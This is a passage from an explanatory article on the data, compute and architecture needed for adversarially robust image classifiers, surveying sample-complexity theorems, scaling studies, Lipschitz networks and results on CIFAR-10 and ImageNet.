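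average robust error ≥ ½ · (1 − n/2^(d−1)) = ½ − n/2^d.

The choice of d makes n/2^d less than 1%, which completes the proof.

A training set the size of CIFAR-10's has n = 50,000. The base-2 logarithm of n is 15.6, which rounds up to 16, so d = 23. There are 2²² = 4,194,304 corners, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so the average robust accuracy is at most 50% + 0.6% = 50.6%.

If the task stays the same, robust accuracy grows with the training set because the learner can memorise more corners. The best it can do on the rest is guess. Random examples often repeat a corner, so the share of corners still unseen after n examples is about e^(−n/4,194,304).

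| Training examples | Corners covered | Best average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.2% | 50.6% |
| 1 million | 21% | 60.6% |
| 4.19 million | 63% | 81.6% |
| 16.4 million | 98% | 99.0% |

About 20 examples are enough for perfect accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy takes about 16 million. Each extra coordinate doubles the number of examples needed for robust accuracy and barely changes the number needed for perfect accuracy.

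The tiny coordinate is a low-magnitude direction that predicts the label perfectly, and an adversary can erase it with a very small perturbation. The large coordinates also determine the label, but by a rule that is hard to learn. If that rule were easy to learn, losing the tiny coordinate would not make the task harder.

### Exponentially many examples are enough

Prach and Lampert also proved an upper bound. Suppose all inputs have coordinates between 0 and 1, and some classifier is perfectly robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size m. Then a nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the label of the closest training example, has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against perturbations of size m/2, provided that

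n ≥ 37 · ⌈1/m⌉^d,

where ⌈1/m⌉ is 1/m rounded up.

Because a classifier robust to changes of size m exists, inputs of different classes must be at least 2m apart. The space can be covered with ⌈1/m⌉^d boxes with sides of length m. If a training example lies in the same box as a test input, the two are at most m apart and must have the same label. If an adversary then moves the test input by up to m/2, it is still within 1.5m of that training example and at least 1.5m from every example of another class, so the nearest neighbour has the right label, apart from exact ties. With 37 times as many training examples as boxes, fewer than 1% of test inputs on average fall in a box without a training example.

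In both theorems, the number of examples can grow exponentially with d, but the upper bound is very loose. For the hypercube with 23 coordinates, the bound is at least 3.5 trillion examples, although 16 million are enough. For CIFAR-10 with m = 8/255, the bound has more than 4,600 digits.

Photographs fill only a small part of pixel space, so far fewer boxes matter. Prach and Lampert measured how the distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour shrinks as the dataset grows. It shrinks as if the images had about 28 dimensions, so halving it would take 2²⁸, or about 270 million, times as many images. They estimate that bringing nearest neighbours to a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. That makes nearest-neighbour classification impractical as a route to robustness, but networks aren't limited in this way because they can learn rules that apply to images far from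 any training example.

An algorithm that needs exponentially many examples also needs exponential time to process them. Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn proved a difference in computation directly, with an example in which finding an accurate and robust classifier takes much more computation than finding an accurate one. Other proofs concern how large a network must be to be robust. Prach and Lampert note that the tasks in these proofs often resemble theirs, with a rule that is hard to learn and a tiny feature that reveals the label.

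Network size doesn't currently seem to limit robustness on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network that had almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training images, even for perturbations of length 1, seven times the usual length. The network was therefore large enough to fit 50,000 images robustly, although learning from many more might require a larger one.

### Robustness that takes only somewhat more data

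The best-known result on sample complexity is less extreme. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. Every coordinate has the same standard deviation σ within a class. They proved that as long as σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single training example is enough for 99% accuracy. For ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, robustness takes a number of examples that grows roughly as

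ε²√d.

More precisely, a constant multiple of this number of training examples is enough, and no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing if it has fewer than a constant multiple of ε²√d / log d examples.

For example, suppose d = 3,072, each coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, σ = 4 and ε = 0.5. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get the weights w of a linear classifier. With one example, each weight is the true value of ±1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 4, so many weights have the wrong sign. On a new unaltered image, the errors in the 3,072 weights largely cancel out, while the small correct parts add up. The average of y w·x is about 3,072, more than three times its standard deviation.

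An ℓ∞ adversary prevents this cancellation. It can shift every coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers y w·x by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, the absolute weights average about 3.3, so the attack lowers the score by 0.5 × 3.3 × 3,072, or roughly 5,050, which is more than the original score of 3,072. With eight examples, there is less noise, so the average absolute weight is only 1.4 and the attack removes 70% of the score.

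| Training examples | Typical accuracy | Typical robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 2% |
| 4 | almost 100% | about 74% |
| 8 | almost 100% | about 99% |

With n examples, the noise per weight is σ/√n. The attack fails once ε times this noise is well below the class signal of 1, which requires n to be larger than about ε²σ². One example still gives good accuracy when σ² is as large as a multiple of √d, but at that noise level n has to grow as ε²√d for the attack to fail.

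This increase is modest compared with the hypercube. Robust learning needs eight examples instead of one, and a fourfold increase in the number of dimensions only doubles the number needed. The extra examples are needed even though there are no low-magnitude directions. The class signal of 1 is larger than the budget in every coordinate, the noise is equal in every direction, and a classifier built from the true θ would have a robust accuracy of almost 100%. So a need for more data can arise because an adversary exploits errors in the weights that would otherwise cancel, and it does not by itself show that robust classifiers have lost access to faint features.

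Schmidt and colleagues then studied a second data model, in which robustness doesn't necessarily require more examples. The two classes are opposite corners of a hypercube, and each example is a copy of its class's corner in which every coordinate has been flipped with a probability slightly below one half. One example is again enough for good accuracy. A linear classifier still needs many more for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes every perturbation smaller than 1.

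This resembles Prach and Lampert's hypercube, where rounding also undoes the attack, but the labels are arranged differently. A single example gives information about the label of every other corner when each class gathers around one corner, but only about its own corner when the labelling is arbitrary.

Schmidt and colleagues also tried rounding on real images. On MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, a fixed layer that pushed pixel values towards the two extremes greatly reduced the number of images needed to train a robust network. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

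### Images without labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that in the Gaussian task the additional examples don't need labels. They set the noise so that n₀ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary classifier to do clearly better than guessing. Robustness then takes about

n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀)

examples. Their learner uses self-training. It fits a classifier to the n₀ labelled examples, uses that classifier to label the others, and averages all of these to get the final weights. They proved that this reaches 99.9% robust accuracy with n₀ true labels and a constant multiple of the number of examples above.

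The procedure works because the first classifier only has to be accurate on unaltered images. Some of its labels are wrong, but if clearly more than half are right, the average still points roughly along θ, and its noise shrinks as the number of images grows. In the example with σ = 4, the classifier trained on one labelled example is right more than 99.9% of the time, so seven unlabelled images would be nearly as useful as seven labelled ones.

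With unlabelled data, robust training needs no more labels than ordinary training, but the total number of images it needs stays about the same or grows by a constant factor. If only a fraction α of the unlabelled images belong to either class and the rest are noise, Carmon and colleagues' analysis requires 1/α times as many relevant images as when all of them are relevant.

Self-training would also work on Prach and Lampert's hypercube. The sign of the tiny coordinate gives the correct label of every unaltered example, so a learner could label any number of them itself. It would still need about 16 million examples, because it has to memorise the corners. In both tasks, a non-robust feature or classifier can supply the labels for training a robust classifier.

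### Do the theorems apply to photographs?

Prach and Lampert describe their lower bound as a worst case, and two of its assumptions have no obvious counterpart in photographs. The number of dimensions depends on n, so the theorem provides a harder task for each larger training set but doesn't identify a fixed task that remains unlearnable as data accumulates. The theorem also averages over all possible labellings, almost all of which have no pattern.

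The proof closely follows the No Free Lunch theorem, and becomes a version of it if we delete the tiny coordinate. The theorem implies that no algorithm can learn an arbitrary labelling from a small sample, with or without an adversary. Networks still learn to classify photographs because the labels of photographs follow regularities that let a network generalise to images unlike any in its training set.

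Robust learning takes far fewer examples when the labels follow a simple rule. Suppose each corner's label depends on only three of the 22 large coordinates, and the learner doesn't know which three or how they determine the label. There are 1,540 ways to choose the coordinates and 256 ways to label their combinations, which gives 394,240 possible rules. A rule that is wrong on more than 1% of corners has less than a 0.99ⁿ chance of fitting n random examples. With 1,750 examples, the chance that any such rule fits them all is below 1%, so a learner that picks any rule that fits and applies it to the rounded coordinates will almost certainly have at least 99% robust accuracy. The tiny coordinate still predicts the label on clean data and is still useless under attack, but robust learning now takes 1,750 examples instead of 16 million.

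Robust features in photographs have some regularity of this kind. A 1-Lipschitz network trained on 50,000 images reaches 62% certified robust accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%. On the hypercube, every learner trained on the same number of examples stays within one percentage point of guessing.

Prach and Lampert liken CIFAR-10 without its middle components to their artificial task, but the robust network still did much better than guessing on this version of the dataset. They suggest that real datasets have the same problem in a less drastic form. These results are compatible with that, but the theorem doesn't establish how much less drastic the problem is.

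*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affects robustness. It found broad agreement that robust models need more training examples than accurate ones, and that the number depends on the dimension and distribution of the data. However, most of the formal results assume unrealistically simple synthetic data, such as uniform distributions or mixtures of Gaussians. The Gaussian task and the hypercube require vastly different amounts of extra data, and neither proof determines where photographs lie between them.

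## Does more training data close the gap in practice?

If robust image classifiers do badly because they have too few training examples, their accuracy should rise as the training set grows. Prach and Lampert tested this by training 1-Lipschitz networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, MNIST and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. They kept compute constant by training for proportionally more passes on smaller subsets.

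On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Across CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of images. It stays near chance on CIFAR-100 while there are few images per class, rises steeply on CIFAR-10, and levels off on MNIST as it approaches 100%.

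At 5 points per doubling, going from 62% to the standard network's 94% would take 6.4 doublings, or about 4.2 million photographs. The true number is probably higher, because each doubling should add less as accuracy rises.

Prach and Lampert also trained three models for longer on a fixed training set. This helped much less than adding data, and the gains levelled off. Since longer training still helped slightly, the extra passes over the smallest sets in the subset experiment probably did little harm. If those passes caused overfitting, the experiment would exaggerate the benefit of adding data.

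A network without convolutions did about as well as the convolutional one when both trained for long enough, although convolutions help a lot in standard training. One possible reason, which Prach and Lampert did not test, is that convolutional filters are good at adding up faint patterns that recur across an image, as in Li and Li's proof, and a robust network benefits less from such patterns.

### Is the network too small or badly designed?

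A network might also fail because it is too small to represent a robust classifier. One piece of evidence against this is the 1-Lipschitz network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly at a budget of 1. Prach and Lampert trained this network, which had no convolutions, for 3,000 passes without cropping or otherwise altering the images. They used a loss designed to make the correct class's score exceed every other score by √2. Both this network and a convolutional network trained the same way did much worse on test images than on training images at every budget.

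Prach and Lampert also considered whether the special layers of 1-Lipschitz networks prevent good generalisation. Most of the difference between the two kinds of network came from the starting weights and from batch normalisation, so they built one architecture with random orthogonal starting weights and moved the normalisation into the loss:

loss = cross-entropy( softmax( s / (std(s) + t) − y ), y ).

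Here s is the list of class scores, std(s) is their standard deviation, and y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. At t = 0, multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the loss, so a tiny lead for the correct class is enough. This setting produced the network mentioned earlier, with 93.2% accuracy and no certified robustness. At t = 1/10, small scores count for less, so lowering the loss requires spreading the scores out. This setting produced the version with 61.7% certified robust accuracy.

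No value of t gave good results on both measures. The test therefore shows that the layers can generalise, but not that they can generalise robustly. A better architecture could still raise robust accuracy on the same data, and later architectures have done so.

### How close is the nearest training image?

Prach and Lampert don't know why accuracy rises with the logarithm of the dataset size, but they offer two possible reasons. One is that a prediction may depend on only a few training images, such as the nearest ones. The chance that the nth image is among them is then proportional to 1/n, and the chances for the first n images add up to roughly the logarithm of n.

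The other reason concerns distance. Suppose the probability that a random image lies within distance r of a test image grows in proportion to r^d*, where d* is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The typical distance to the nearest of n images then shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/d*),

which is close to a straight line in log n as long as log n is small compared with d*. The earlier estimate of at least 10³¹ images for a nearest neighbour at a distance of about 1 comes from this formula, with d* at about 28.

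The estimate assumes that the pattern seen with up to 50,000 images continues over another 26 powers of ten. It also implies that the nearest neighbour is now at a distance of about 9. If images behaved as though they had 20 dimensions at shorter distances, the same calculation would give a few times 10²³ images, which is far fewer but still out of reach.

A distance of 1 is also a somewhat arbitrary target. A nearest-neighbour classifier withstands a perturbation of 0.14 whenever the nearest image of another class is at least 0.28 further away than the nearest image of the right class, however far away both are. The estimate is therefore a reason not to rely on nearest neighbours, but we can't infer from it how many images a network needs.

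### When more data widens the gap

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved that additional training data can widen the gap between robust and standard classifiers in average loss on unaltered test data. This gap measures how much robust training increases loss on unaltered data, not robust accuracy.

One analysis used linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes, with a loss of −y w·x, a limit on the size of each weight and an ℓ∞ adversary of size ε. In both standard and robust training, the weight on a coordinate depends on the average of yx for that coordinate over the training examples, which estimates the class signal. Standard training gives the coordinate the largest allowed weight, with the sign of that average. Robust training does the same if the average is larger than ε in absolute value, and otherwise sets the weight to zero.

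The table gives the expected gap for a class signal of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and a maximum weight of 1.

| Training examples | Gap at ε = 0.5 | Gap at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

At ε = 0.5, the gap grows at first because standard training benefits sooner from a noisy estimate, then shrinks once the estimate is precise enough for robust training to keep the feature too. At ε = 1.5, the adversary can reverse the signal, so robust training drops the feature more reliably as data increases, and the gap grows towards a limit and never closes.

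A feature is non-robust when its signal is smaller than the budget, so the result means that more data cannot give a robust classifier the benefit that a standard classifier gets from such features. The result is compatible with Prach and Lampert's curves, because a robust classifier can still learn to use the remaining features better. Chen and colleagues use a loss that depends on the size of the weights, so a large gap in loss may correspond to a small gap in accuracy.

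### Training on generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers have used diffusion models, which can generate any number of new images in the same style. Prach and Lampert trained on up to a million such images, again for 3,000 passes, so training on larger sets also used more compute. Certified robust accuracy kept rising with more images, but the gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. The estimated accuracy for randomized smoothing continued to improve strongly.

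They compare their results with the 78.1% certified robust accuracy that Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, reached with a million generated images. Not all of the difference between 62% and 78.1% comes from data, because Hu and colleagues also used a better network. *LipNeXt* lists results with and without generated images, which separates the two effects:

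| Network | Parameters | Certified at 36/255, photographs only | Certified at 36/255, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (Hu and colleagues) | 83 million | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 70.6% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 73.2% | 79.2% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | not reported | 81.7% |

Adding a million images to 50,000 doubles the dataset 4.4 times, so the gains of 6 to 8 points work out to between 1.4 and 1.9 points per doubling, compared with 5 in Prach and Lampert's experiments with photographs. Generated images may improve accuracy less than photographs do, but these networks also started from a higher accuracy, where more data may already help less.

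Network size can limit the gain too. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) found that generated images gave gains of up to 5.28 points across four architectures. The networks that gained most had the largest difference between training and test accuracy. That difference mostly disappeared with generated data, whether there were 1, 5 or 10 million extra images. Once a network does no better on its training images than on new ones, more images of the same kind can't help much unless the network can fit them better. The transformer-based network in *LipShiFT* (2025) gained only 2.08 points from generated data.

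Larger networks need more data. Without generated training images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its certified robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Even larger versions were more accurate on unaltered images but less robust, a problem known as robust overfitting. With generated images, enlarging the network from 256 to 512 million parameters improved certified accuracy at all three budgets tested.

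### The best published results

The first row below gives the record accuracy under attack for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. The other rows give the best results with deterministic certificates, which hold with certainty. Randomized smoothing can certify more, and its variants led the public leaderboard for certified robustness in September 2023, according to Hu and colleagues. But its guarantees hold only with high probability, and it takes so much computation that researchers typically test it on just 1% of the ImageNet validation images.

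| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Network | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | WideResNet, 94 layers | 300 million |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 92.7% | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 36/255 | 41.2% | 57.0% | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | none |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | none |

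The first result is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Brau and colleagues still named it as the state of the art in October 2026. A month earlier, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) had reported 76.6% at the same budget for a network that behaves randomly at test time. Its attack averages over 20 random runs at each step, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the record for ordinary networks. Defences have often failed under stronger attacks than their inventors tried, so this one still needs independent testing.

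Certified results under the ℓ∞ norm are much lower. At 8/255, *Raising the Bar* reports 41.8% certified accuracy with generated data. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, lists about 35% for methods that don't use generated data, and those methods classify only 49–52% of unaltered images correctly. BRONet, which was trained for ℓ2 robustness, kept 68.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255. Robustness to one kind of perturbation therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to another.

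LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94% for Prach and Lampert's standard network and 76.8% for their robust one. Almost all of the accuracy that robust training seemed to lose at this budget was therefore recoverable. Certified robust accuracy is still about 12 points below the standard network's accuracy, but that gap used to be 32 points.

The best ordinary classifiers, however, are more accurate than that small standard network. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports a record accuracy of 99.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, reached in 2019. It also finds that the ten most robust networks in each of its categories are 4.6 to 15.1 points less accurate than the median ordinary network. On ImageNet, the best ordinary network reached 91.0%, while robust networks published in 2024 averaged 77.4%.

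ImageNet networks seem to be limited by size as well as data. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised its certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, without any added images. Generated images also helped on ImageNet, raising the certified accuracy of BRONet, which has 86 million parameters, from 37.6% to 40.7% at a budget of 36/255. That is close to what LipNeXt achieved with 2 billion parameters and no generated data.

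Certified figures also depend on correct software. A certificate divides the lead by a bound on how strongly the network can react to changes in its input. Brau and colleagues note that a common way of computing this bound can underestimate it if the program stops too early. They also warn that LipNeXt's use of low-precision arithmetic makes its guarantee depend on rounding throughout training and testing, though they don't report any errors in LipNeXt's published results.

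### Would scale alone be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far adversarial training at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could go with more data and larger networks. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they become. The quality of the images changes B and E.

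The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images as good as real CIFAR-10 photographs. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024. The study's best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. Gaining the remaining 16 points would take about 30 doublings of compute, with an average gain of half a point per doubling.

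The prediction applies to one training method and one family of networks, extrapolated across nine powers of ten. Better methods can shift the curve. A smaller network trained on more images beat the previous record by about one point, with the same training compute and less than a third of the parameters. The paper concludes that scale alone is too slow and that progress needs more efficient training and better architectures.

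They then examined why the curve might level off below 100%. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. The people misclassified many of them and were about 25 percentage points less accurate than on the unaltered versions. Assuming that people would correctly classify every image the network got right, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%.

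Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the original class was no longer recognisable. About 39% of these looked enough like another class to fool most of the people. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for humans rises to 96.5%.

The usual ℓ∞ budget is therefore large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 images show. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that images of different classes are far apart, because a perturbed frog can look like a bird without resembling any particular bird in the dataset. However, three people are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than human vision, so the 90% doesn't measure human robust accuracy.

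This limit probably matters much less for the ℓ2 budget of 36/255, since an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can be twelve times as long in ℓ2 norm. Few images should change class within the smaller ℓ2 distance, so ambiguous images probably don't explain the errors that remain at that budget.

### Do generated images contain new information?

A diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10 is trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. Its images can't contain information about frogs or trucks beyond what is in those photographs and what its designers built into the model. If the model had been trained on a larger collection, the gain could come from the extra real data, passed on indirectly through the generated images.

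Hu and colleagues trained their generator only on the CIFAR-10 training set, but they used outside data to select its images. A classifier pre-trained on 940 million other images scored how well each generated image matched its intended class, and they discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. This filtering could pass on some knowledge from the larger collection by removing images with misleading labels, but it could not add images. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94%, about the same as that of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The filtering therefore seems unlikely to account for most of the 8-point gain, but confirming this would require a comparison with unfiltered images or with a filter trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

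If most of the gain comes from the generator, the 50,000 photographs contain more information about robust features than robust training extracts from them directly. The number of images a robust classifier needs would then depend on how it learns, and the gain of 5 points per doubling would be specific to particular networks and training methods.

Generated images would not help in Prach and Lampert's hypercube task, where learning robustly takes exponentially many examples, because a generator would have to guess the label of any corner missing from its training set. On CIFAR-10, generated images improve robust accuracy on real test photographs, so the generator must have learned regularities that hold beyond its training images. Robust features in photographs are much easier to learn than the hypercube's arbitrary labelling.

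Generated images are an imperfect substitute for photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues measured their quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. By their fit, scaling could not reduce the loss below 0.56 with one of their best generators, which had a distance of 1.76, or below 0.48 with a hypothetical generator with a distance of 0. But a network trained entirely on generated images reached 71.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the previous record, which was set by a network whose training set included real photographs.
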